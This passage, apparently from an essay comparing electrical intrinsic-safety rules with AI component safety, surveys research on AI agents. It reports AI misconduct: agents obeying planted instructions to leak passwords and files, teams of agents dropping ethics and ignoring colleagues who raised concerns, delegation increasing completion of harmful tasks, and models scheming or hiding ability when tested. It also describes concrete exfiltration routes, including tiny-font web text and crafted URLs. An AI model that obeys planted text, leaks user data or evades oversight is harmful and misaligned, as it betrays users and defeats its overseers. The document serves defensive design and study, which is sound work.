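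In the electrical counterpart, a circuit with both capacitance and inductance could ignite gas even though each was within its own limit. The 50% rule was a workable fix because only a few quantities matter in a circuit, and laboratories can test combinations of them in gas. Deciding which capabilities matter in an AI system takes judgement. Wang and colleagues chose eight, which form 28 pairs, but another team might reasonably list eighty, which form 3,160.

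### Instructions that arrive as data

A language model receives its user's request as text, along with the contents of files, web pages and tool results. If a web page contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though the user had given it. A model that is safe with ordinary requests can therefore use its tools to harm the user after reading a page that could do nothing by itself.

In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 agents, each combining one of four harnesses with one of five models. Each of the 328 test cases was an ordinary office task with one harmful instruction added. In most cases the instruction was in an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, a stored memory or an outside tool, and in the rest it was in the user's own message. For one task, writing a manual, they made separate versions with the instruction in a file, a web page and a skill.

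Of the 6,560 runs, 68.0% were unsafe. The agent also completed the task in 97% of the unsafe runs, so a builder who checked only the finished work would have noticed nothing wrong.

Safety depended on which model was paired with which harness. It also depended on the route, since the same kind of trick could have very different effects when it came through a file rather than a tool. A supplier that tests its model in one harness therefore cannot assume the result applies in another.

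Zhou and colleagues used planted instructions that fitted the task closely and added no defences, so the 68% is not an everyday rate. In a smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, three models from Anthropic's Claude family acted on planted instructions in none of 27 trials.

This cause has no electrical counterpart. The transmitter's current carries information to the controller, but no pattern of current can raise the barrier's voltage limit, which depends on the diodes. Under the standards, the assessor also assumes that any programmable chip has failed, so the instructions the chip receives don't affect the assessment. In an AI system, the model that reads a planted instruction often also determines whether the system acts on it.

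### Behaviour that changes with context

A component can become less safe even when nothing it is combined with is harmful. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents, and to 7.9% with documents that contained no harmful answers. Sometimes the model used harmless facts in a harmful way, and sometimes it drew on its own knowledge despite instructions to use only the documents.

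These models date from 2023 and 2024, and not all of them got worse. A later experiment separated the possible reasons. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five openly available models the same harmful questions with different kinds of document, and measured how often they answered correctly:

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
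|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Documents that covered the same topic but lacked the answer lowered the figure for three models and raised it slightly for two. Unrelated documents lowered it to almost zero for all five, so adding a harmless component improved safety. The models may have failed to find an answer in the documents, which is weaker protection than refusing to give one.

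Other agents are also part of a model's context. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams whose members all ran on the same model. Each task set business success against ethics. Ten of them asked for proposals to clients, based on cases in which US regulators had acted against real companies. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

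Managers in these teams split the work into narrow parts, and agents given narrow parts tended to leave ethics out. When some agents raised concerns, their colleagues stopped emailing them.

A newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap on the proposals and on a medical task but left it unchanged on a news recommender. Two OpenAI models mostly showed no gap, but this is only weak reassurance because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team.

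Several of the same researchers then looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026). They used five Claude models to compare a single programming agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because reaching 95% meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and the researchers measured the share of cases that the software caught.

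With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's share on the sepsis task was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same model's team did only 3 points worse. Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse, with a gap of about 1 point on sepsis and at least 12 on the recommender. Because the gap varies this much between tasks, a supplier could hardly publish a fixed allowance for teamwork like the electrical safety factor of 1.5.

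In the sepsis task, the gap arose mainly because no agent took responsibility for the whole. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. The true share may be lower, because the AI model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

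Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and give every agent a written safety specification. This usually brought the team back to a single agent's level. When Opus 4.1 wrote proposals, a team with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

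Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, tested a simpler arrangement, in which one agent passes work to another that runs on the same model. They gave six models 49 harmful tasks. The table shows how many tasks each model carried out in full:

| Model | Alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 14 |
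| GPT-5 | 11 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 38 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7 | 31 |

Delegation made Claude safer, because the first agent usually refused and the second often refused the requests that the first passed on. It made GPT-5, DeepSeek and Qwen more dangerous, while the changes for Kimi and Gemini were too small to be meaningful. Delegation may not account for all of the increase in danger, because the first agent's instructions also pressured it to finish the task.

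Ying and colleagues tried several remedies, and one made DeepSeek safer but GPT-5 less safe. With this remedy, which was meant to make the first agent accountable, DeepSeek passed on 6% of tasks with their harmful purpose intact, down from 65%. With it, GPT-5 carried out 26 tasks in full, up from 18.

Spera's rule cannot describe such results because its framework assumes that any part of a safe system is also safe, so adding a component can never make an unsafe system safe. A team that is safe only with its safety lead violates this assumption, as does a model that becomes less dangerous when given unrelated documents to read. To predict these effects, a builder would need to know how each model responds to the others, which a list of capabilities does not show.

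The loop has a partly similar problem, because parts of some transmitters run hotter at a lower voltage. The laboratory can consider every voltage up to Ui, since voltage is a single number with a known range. A model's context, however, can include any document, role or mixture of other agents. A supplier can test a sample of contexts, but the experiments with documents and teams did not reveal a worst case that would cover the rest. Zheng and colleagues warn that strong test results for a model do not establish that the complete system will fail safely in unforeseen conditions.

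## What limits could an AI component declare?

A barrier's diodes limit its voltage whatever program the controller behind it runs. An AI component could have the same kind of limits if ordinary software or hardware around the model enforced them. For example, a payment service might cap transfers at a total of $100 a day, however the model worded its request.

To do the work of an entity parameter, a limit has to meet the conditions that voltage and current meet. The supplier must be able to measure it, it must hold whatever the model does, and builders need a known rule for combining it with other components' limits. They also need to know which harms it leaves out. The candidates compare as follows:

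| Candidate | Measurable? | Holds whatever the model does? | How it combines | Harms it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data and tools | Yes | Yes, if the tools enforce it | Pool the properties | Mistakes, false answers |
| Labels on data | Yes, for tools with a clear meaning | Yes, if the labels are right | Lowest trust, shared readers | Altered text, misled choices |
| Caps on spending and rate | Yes | Yes | Add | Harm from a single permitted action |
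| Cap on force | Yes | Yes, if the cut-off is fast enough | Depends on the arrangement | Sharp or hot objects |
| Behavioural contract | In part | Only where software checks each action | Failure rates add, at worst | Whatever the contract omits |
| Test score | For the sample only | No | No known rule | Anything outside the test |

### Why a test score is not a limit

Suppliers already publish safety figures, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks with planted instructions on agents built on GPT-5.5, and none succeeded, even without added defences. Based on that sample, the true success rate for attacks like these is probably below 0.4%. But they warn that the result may reflect only the attacks in the benchmark, since a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model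 tested.

Spark tests are samples too. But hydrogen does not search for the one spark the laboratory missed, and an attacker does search.

Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that use planted instructions. In *Prompt injection* (2025), he reports that 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adapted their attacks as they went. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of them. One defence, MELON, stopped every attack from a fixed set but only 11% of the adaptive ones.

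Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 emails has a 64% chance of at least one success, and one who sends 100 is almost certain to succeed at least once.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a rule for combining test evidence, under which a claim about a deployed system is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. A missing calibration file can therefore undermine an otherwise complete record of a robot's contact forces. The rule is similar to the intrinsic safety rule for levels of protection, under which an ia transmitter on an ib barrier makes an ib loop. The evidence rule helps a reviewer decide how much to trust a claim, but it does not limit what the system can do.

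### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An AI component's access is easier to bound than its behaviour. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) lists three properties that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent may then fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. If any one of the three properties is missing, this kind of theft cannot happen.

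Suppliers have fixed most of the published cases by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do this for a user who connects tools from several suppliers, which is easy with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to models. A single tool can also have all three properties. GitHub's MCP server could read public reports from strangers, read private code, and publish what it found by proposing changes to a project.

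Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. An agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something, such as a file or a bank balance, or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting again from an empty context must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

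Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of A and C "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, as in a test environment. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk".

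Ayzenberg's reply implies that a supplier alone cannot declare whether a tool has property B, because a file tool has it in a payroll folder but not in an empty test folder. The supplier can state what the tool can reach, and the builder has to add how sensitive that material is, much as a loop's designer adds the cable's figures.

Otherwise, access meets the conditions well. A builder can read it from a tool's code and settings, and the tool can enforce it whatever the model outputs. The combination rule is to pool the properties of all the parts and reject the assembly if it has all three. This is a case of Spera's rule for capabilities, with A, B and C as a minimal unsafe set. Spera assumes that adding a part never makes a system safer. This holds for access, because a new tool cannot reduce what the others can reach, though it fails for behaviour.

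Meta suggests that tools could declare their own Rule of Two properties. Software could then predict whether an action would succeed, fail or need approval.

### Three components that pass and an assistant that fails

Suppose a builder assembles an office assistant from a model that reads web pages, a tool that reads private files, and a tool that sends email. Each has one of the three properties:

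| Configuration | A: untrusted input | B: private data | C: sends data out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads web pages | Yes | No | No | Pass |
| File tool | No | Yes | No | Pass |
| Email tool | No | No | Yes | Pass |
| Model and file tool | Yes | Yes | No | Pass |
| Model and email tool | Yes | No | Yes | Pass |
| File tool and email tool | No | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Fail** |
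| All three, with email only to the user's own address | Yes | Yes | No | Pass |

Every component passes on its own, and so does every pair. Pooling their properties reveals the problem without any tests or a list of tricks that might fool the model.

The fix is to make the email tool refuse any recipient except the user. Text planted in a web page might still cause the model to collect passwords from the files and email them, but the email would go to the user. The tool's own code has to enforce this restriction, because planted text could override a restriction that exists only in the model's instructions. If the user wants to email other people, a person can approve each message.

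Restricting either of the other two components works less well. Without the file tool, the assistant could still send fraudulent messages in the user's name, and the email account is itself a sensitive system. If the model read only trusted websites, a planted instruction could still arrive in a private file, such as a downloaded invoice.

The table also assumes that reading a web page sends nothing out. If the model can compose web addresses, it can open one on the attacker's site that contains a password, and the attacker's server will record it. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2025) describes such a case in Google's programming tool Antigravity. Text in a tiny font on a web page led the model to collect passwords and code, then open a malicious site to pass them on. A model with unrestricted browsing therefore has both A and C, and restricting the email tool would not fix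 the assistant. Meta's example travel assistant avoids this by opening only addresses from trusted sources, never ones the agent has constructed.

Like the 50% rule, the Rule of Two errs on the side of caution. It rules out the original assistant even when the user only wants to email a colleague a summary of a public web page. To allow that and still block the theft, software has to track where each piece of information came from.

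### Labels that travel with the data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, attaches a label to every piece of data an agent handles. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain, the label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. Software outside the model works out the label of anything that combines two pieces of data:

- If either piece is untrusted, the result is untrusted.
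- Only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Before a tool acts, the software compares the labels with a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies that suffice for most tools. The first allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. The second allows a tool to send data out if that same condition holds, or if every recipient is already allowed to read the data.

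With these policies, the office assistant can keep an unrestricted email tool. It can send a summary of a public web page to anyone. It can also send the user's private budget to her accountant when she asks, because the decision is based on her own request. But once the model has read the web page, its decisions count as untrusted, and the assistant can send the budget only to people already on the budget's list of readers.

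This would soon leave an agent unable to act, because almost every task involves some untrusted text. FIDES therefore replaces such text with a name before the main model sees it. The main model can pass the name to a tool without reading the text. If the text needs summarising, a second model with no access to tools reads it and stores the summary under another name.

Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text, such as when the user wants a calendar entry if any email contains a meeting request. The second model can then answer with a single yes or no. An attacker might force the wrong answer but cannot fit a new instruction into one bit, so a policy may allow actions based on the answer.

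A limit in bits looks promising as an entity parameter because bits can be added. For example, eight yes-or-no answers can carry one character of text. However, FIDES gives a combination the larger of two capacities instead of their sum, so a builder who relied on the limit would have to count the answers separately. Costa and colleagues also left this feature out of their main experiments.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the two models more strictly. The main model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any data. Untrusted data can then determine which branches the agent follows but can't add a step. Willison welcomed CaMeL as a break from more than two years of alarmingly slow progress.

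### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of planted instructions. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent that used GPT-4o. FIDES reduced this to 21 without policy checks and to none with them. The checks alone also reduced the basic agent's total to zero, so the reason to hide text is to keep the agent useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

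| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Some of the loss comes from the model's difficulty with hidden text. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures are unavoidable under these policies. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill, and the labels can't distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from one an attacker planted.

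Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to labels, because many real agents without them ask a person before every consequential action. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, a basic agent of that kind needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Label checks reduced this to 32, and FIDES to 19. When nobody was available to approve actions, the basic agent completed 24% of the tasks and FIDES 50%. Prudentia, a successor that tells the model which policies apply so that it can plan around them, completed 59%. Fewer requests may also lead people to review each one more carefully, since people who see too many start to agree without reading.

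CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks in which several agents work together. Across five models, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### When protected agents work together

CaMeL's guarantee depends on a condition, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system can leak data when nobody checks that condition. They gave CaMeL protection to each of three agents. One searched a database, one sent messages, and a coordinator assigned work to both. A user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The system followed an instruction planted in the database and emailed the information to an outside address.

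The first two agents to handle the text treated it as untrusted, so it could not change their programs. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats any request as coming from a trusted user. The messaging agent therefore treated the planted instruction as part of the request and wrote a program with an extra step.

Each agent's contract would consist of an assumption that its instructions contain only trusted text and a guarantee that untrusted data will not add actions. The coordinator's output did not meet the messaging agent's assumption, and comparing the two would have exposed the mismatch, just as comparing Uo with Ui does. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source can fail this way if users can ask any of the agents to pass one tool's result to another tool.

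The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a separate package of data. Software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's main model never sees the data. On average across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the new rule reduced the completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

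A score like the 0.2% can also mislead. All of those attacks used the same gap between agents, so an attacker who knew about the gap could target it, but the low figure makes the attacks look like bad luck.

Even multi-CaMeL controls only which actions the agents can take, so false data can still lead them to choose the wrong permitted action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead an agent to click through to a malicious site, because the agent's program already included a step for dismissing cookie notices.

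Policies are little help when an agent works by clicking on a screen. Software can check an email tool's recipient, but a click at a certain point might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Labels therefore suit tools whose actions have a definite meaning. Foerster and colleagues' agents also kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, because the planner had to anticipate everything the screen might show.

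The software that enforces the labels can also have faults. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's program sometimes misses the influence of untrusted data on a decision, and multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. They add that established ways of confining software may not be enough for agents that act strategically. Unlike a controller connected to a diode barrier, a capable model might search for and find a weakness in the program that confines it.

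### Caps on money, rate and force

Spending caps are the closest equivalent to electrical limits. If an assistant has two payment tools with limits of $200 and $300 a day, it can spend at most $500 a day, just as currents add when two barriers feed the same wire. The bank can enforce the limits without knowing that an AI system is involved.

The cap has to limit the total amount transferred. A limit of $50 per transfer doesn't do this if the number of transfers is unlimited. A limit of $100 a day for each agent allows $1,000 a day if the system runs ten copies of the agent, so the cap should apply to the account they share. Even a cap of $100 a day on that account allows $36,500 in transfers over a year if nobody checks it.

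Caps work less well when harm does not grow with the amount capped. A limit of ten emails an hour reduces spam, but one email is enough to leak a password. A cap on computing time limits the bill and the number of attempts an agent can make, but an agent can delete a folder in a few seconds. A more capable model can also do more in the same time, so a compute cap that is adequate for this year's model may not be for the next, whereas the energy needed to ignite hydrogen stays the same.

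Force is a physical quantity, so a robot's limits can be much like a barrier's. Singh and colleagues describe a test stand for a warehouse robot on which a safety relay trips if the gripper's contact with an object exceeds the permitted range. The relay works regardless of what the robot's model outputs. But it takes time to act, and an arm moving at one metre per second travels 5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. The designer has to allow for this, as a laboratory does for the overshoot of a transistor limiter. A force cap also rests on an assumption about what the robot is holding, because a force that is harmless from a padded gripper can be dangerous from a knife.

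Cutting the power is safe in a measuring loop and usually in a warehouse, but not in a drone. Zheng and colleagues recommend a monitor that hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the learned controller breaks a constraint. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the simpler controller, so nobody has to prove anything about the learned one. A supplier using this design would have to declare how quickly the handover happens and in which conditions the simpler controller works.

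### Contracts about behaviour

A supplier might want to promise more than access and quantities, for instance that an agent gives accurate answers or recognises pedestrians. Zheng and colleagues propose written contracts for such components. A contract for a vision system would state the conditions the system assumes, such as sensor quality and lighting, and the properties its output should have, including a measure of uncertainty. If those conditions are not met, the component should report "unknown" instead of guessing.

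Zheng and colleagues don't regard these contracts as guarantees by themselves. Because learned components behave unpredictably, many of the promises have to be probabilistic, such as giving a correct answer 99% of the time.

Failure probabilities can be combined, because the chance that at least one component fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If two components each fail in 1% of uses, a system that uses both has a failure in at most 2% of uses. For a task with 100 such steps, however, the bound is 100%, which gives no assurance. Even if the failures were independent, only about 37% of those tasks would finish without a failure.

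The rule also needs failure rates that hold in the builder's system. In tests by An and colleagues, a contract based on Llama-3-8B's failure rate without documents would have been wrong by a factor of 26 once the model was given harmless documents. IEC avoids this difficulty by not letting assessors rely on failure rates.

A behavioural promise becomes a limit if software can check every action against it. For example, a program can enforce "the agent never refunds more than the customer paid" by comparing the two amounts and blocking any refund that is too large. No simple program can enforce "the agent never gives misleading advice".

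### Text that a person reads

Limits on access have a great advantage over tests because nobody has to list the ways a model might fail. An email tool that can send messages only to its owner cannot leak files to a stranger, whether the attempt results from a planted instruction, a programming error or a model pursuing its own aims.

But much of what AI systems produce is text for people, and this advantage doesn't apply to it. Adding one character can change a dose from 10 to 100 milligrams. A long answer is not more dangerous than a short one, so text has no quantity that corresponds to energy. Meta excludes agents' mistakes and false answers from its Rule of Two.

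FIDES has the same gap. An email could tell the model that summarises a mailbox to return an empty summary, and the system could deliver that summary without breaking the policy on actions. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with its checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and counted none as real. Across the experiments, the cases they discounted included attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. Discounting such attacks is reasonable in a test of information flow, but a user who acted on the altered text might still count the attack as real.

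A person who reads an assistant's output can also complete an attack that the limits were supposed to stop. Suppose the repaired office assistant reads a hostile web page and then tells its user to forward a file to an address "for verification". The assistant cannot send the file, but the user can. People usually have access to their own private data and can write to anyone, so applying the Rule of Two strictly would mean counting them as components with properties B and C. Almost any assistant that reads untrusted pages and advises its user would then fail the rule.

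A builder can limit a model's text by letting it choose only from replies that people have written. A clinic's assistant with 200 approved replies would convey less than eight bits per answer, and doctors could review every reply in advance. But the assistant could still tell a patient having a heart attack that there was no need to see a doctor. The harm depends on whether the reply suits the patient, and limiting the length of the text or the number of choices can't ensure that it does.

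## What must an AI supplier tell the builder of a system?

The designer of a loop does not need to open the transmitter, because its certificate and control drawing give the limits and the permitted connections. A company that builds on another's model needs something similar, especially for behaviour that no tool can limit. The nearest equivalent would be a component safety case, a supplier's argument, with evidence and conditions of use, that a component is safe to build into other people's systems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that developers of leading models do not supply one. They tested how much a customer could do with the closest substitute.

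### A robot maker borrows a safety case

In their trial, a team of four worked for 12 weeks on the problems of RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots share a workspace with people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wanted a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for its models, in which it argued that they could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of their own. It argued that harmful scheming requires both great stealth and at least a basic awareness of the situation, and that its tests showed the model lacked at least one of these. The team treated the document as a supplier's component case and tried to build RobotCorp's own case on it.

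The two did not match:

| | Google DeepMind's case | What RobotCorp needed |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Inside Google | RobotCorp's product development team |
| Harm excluded | "Severe" harm, which reviewers took to mean over $1 billion | Over $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
| Oversight | Google's own, assumed adequate | RobotCorp's, not yet built |
| What the evidence covers | The model as Google DeepMind tested it | The model with RobotCorp's tools and permissions |

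The most damaging row was the one on oversight, where Google DeepMind had assumed that the checks a company uses on its employees would also work on a scheming model. RobotCorp would receive the model but not Google's reviewers, monitoring or access rules. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the argument, though presented as being about what the model could not do, actually depended on Google's controls. A transmitter's certificate would have the same problem if it relied on a barrier that the manufacturer keeps at its own factory.

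The evidence was also weak. The stealth tests were deliberately less realistic than real work, and in two of the five tasks the comparison with human performance gave the opposite result. A model that recognised a test might hide its ability, and RobotCorp's tools and memory could give the agent stealth that the tested model lacked. Barrett had led an earlier review that raised many of these objections, so the trial isn't an independent check on them.

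RobotCorp benefited most from the known objections listed in the published case and its review, because the team could design around them. The team kept the argument about inability only as extra support and expected to drop it from the next version. It withdrew the assumption about oversight because nobody had quantified it and no measurement could have disproved it. The team replaced that assumption with a claim RobotCorp could test, namely that its checks would prevent or detect a stated share of harmful changes planted by an opponent who codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer.

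The new checks do not require a reviewer to outwit the agent. Software blocks any change that doesn't correspond to an approved requirement. Several tools test the code on systems the agent cannot alter, and another tool examines all the agent's changes together, since an attack could be spread over several changes that each look harmless. Reviewers judge safety-relevant changes before reading the agent's explanation of them. As a backstop, the robot has hardware limits that no program can override.

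By the end of the trial, RobotCorp still could not justify using the agent, and its managers were deciding only whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering the evidence. The safety target was a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. The team allowed 1 in 20,000 of that for malicious people, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. These shares can be added together, as currents can, if the team counts every possible accident under exactly one heading.

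However, nobody derived the 1 in 10,000, and no supplier could support such a figure by testing alone. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of harm from scheming is below 1 in 40,000 would require observing about 120,000 three-month deployments without a failure.

The trial was done on paper, without running the agent or measuring a control, so it provides no evidence of how well the new checks would work. Anyone can find the mismatches in the table without an experiment, by comparing the two sets of requirements.

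Barrett and colleagues want developers to publish the conditions under which a safety claim holds and what the builder must do to meet them. They also ask developers to describe how the model fails and how attackers can exploit it. They want capability test results for an identified version of the model, from which a builder can judge how strong an opponent its controls must withstand.

The most convenient component case would show that a model cannot cause harm even without oversight. Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to fail for the most capable models, because those models are becoming stealthier and more aware of their situation. A case showing that a model would not try to cause harm would be just as useful to builders, but Barrett and colleagues know of none. Until such a case exists, each builder has to design and justify its own controls, which RobotCorp's team found difficult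 even on paper.

### What suppliers hand over in other industries

The recommendations borrow from three engineering standards:

| Standard | Field | What the supplier provides |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | A safety manual, with failure modes, failure rates and conditions for safe use |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | Assumptions about use and surroundings, safety requirements, failure analyses, validation results and a safety manual |
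| EN 50129 | Railway signalling | Application conditions, which are rules for whoever installs, operates and maintains the product |

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains why the manual is necessary. The manufacturer of a level sensor knows how the sensor can fail, but only the company that installs it knows what else is in the safety system, what conditions the sensor will face, and who will be available to inspect and test it. The manual therefore has to give that company everything it needs from the manufacturer.

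IEC 61508 requires the manual but not a certificate, so a product with only a certificate does not comply. Anyone can issue a certificate, it may cover only a few clauses of the standard, and any figures on it may describe the best case for a single application. The 61508 Association therefore wants certificates to identify the hardware and software versions, the functions assessed, the limits of the assessment and the accompanying manual. It adds that a reliability grade applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to shut-off valve, so a component's certificate can state only the highest grade the component could support.

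Some entries in a manual are numbers that a builder can use directly. For devices that communicate through one industrial protocol, the OPC Foundation's *Safety manual* specification requires the manual to state the probability of dangerous failure for each connection and explain how to calculate the response time.

Car makers buy many chips and programs whose suppliers did not know which car would use them. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier imagines a typical use and derives safety requirements from it. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists the resulting assumptions about timing, electrical characteristics and the safety mechanisms that the rest of the car must provide. The chip maker Renesas gives the example of hardware that relies on the surrounding system to protect messages end to end.

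Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from a safety manual for its chips, makes the customer, as system integrator, responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption. If an assumption does not fit the new car, an impact analysis follows. Customers also have testing to do. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* describes network software that its supplier, HCC Embedded, divides into modules, each with its own full development record. After a customer chooses its modules, someone still has to tailor them to the car and write new tests for its requirements and assumptions.

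The safety case for a railway line has to account for the application conditions of every product on it. If the signalling designer cannot meet a condition, such as a yearly inspection, the designer passes it on to the operator in writing.

A manual for RobotCorp's coding agent could follow the same pattern. It might state that the results hold for one version of the model with a listed set of tools, and that the agent must have no write access to the systems that test its code. It might also list the kinds of faulty code the agent has produced and the instructions that led to them. RobotCorp could check each condition before the agent wrote anything.

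### Joining one safety case to another

Even a good component case has to fit into the builder's own argument. In the early 2000s Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, developed a way to divide safety cases into modules, partly for aircraft computers that run several suppliers' programs. Each module lists the claims it supports, the claims it relies on other modules to support and the context it assumes. A written contract records which module supports each required claim. This is assume-guarantee reasoning applied to arguments instead of devices. If Google DeepMind's case had been such a module, it would have listed "adequate oversight" as a claim that another module had to support, and RobotCorp would have seen at once that nothing supported it.

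Newer work on AI also uses the word "module", but its modules let a builder reuse the structure of an argument, while the designer of an intrinsically safe loop can reuse the laboratory's results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 112 studies to produce reusable templates. A builder takes a template, such as an argument that a new system is no riskier than the one it replaces, and fills in their own claim and evidence. This saves work and makes gaps easier to spot.

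Their worked example shows how much still depends on the builder's evidence. A government office replaced one of the two people who score tenders with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic tenders, the reviewers' inconsistency was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the office could safely adopt the system. If the percentages are shares of the tenders, the difference is less than half a tender, so it doesn't show an improvement. Consistency is also a poor measure of accuracy, since two reviewers can agree on a bad score.

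The weakest-link rule from Singh and colleagues helps a builder see how far such evidence reaches. A reviewer grades each kind of evidence as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong, and counts anything unclear as Absent. If *e*(*d*) is the grade for evidence *d*, the highest grade that a claim *D* can have is

*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over all the evidence that *D* needs.

Suppose a supplier tests an agent on imitation websites and claims that it is safe to use with real accounts. The test records may be Strong, but the evidence about planted instructions is Weak, and there is no evidence that the permission system would contain the agent in a real account. The claim's grade is therefore Absent, and running ten times as many tasks would not raise the grade. The supplier can still make the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks on the imitation sites.

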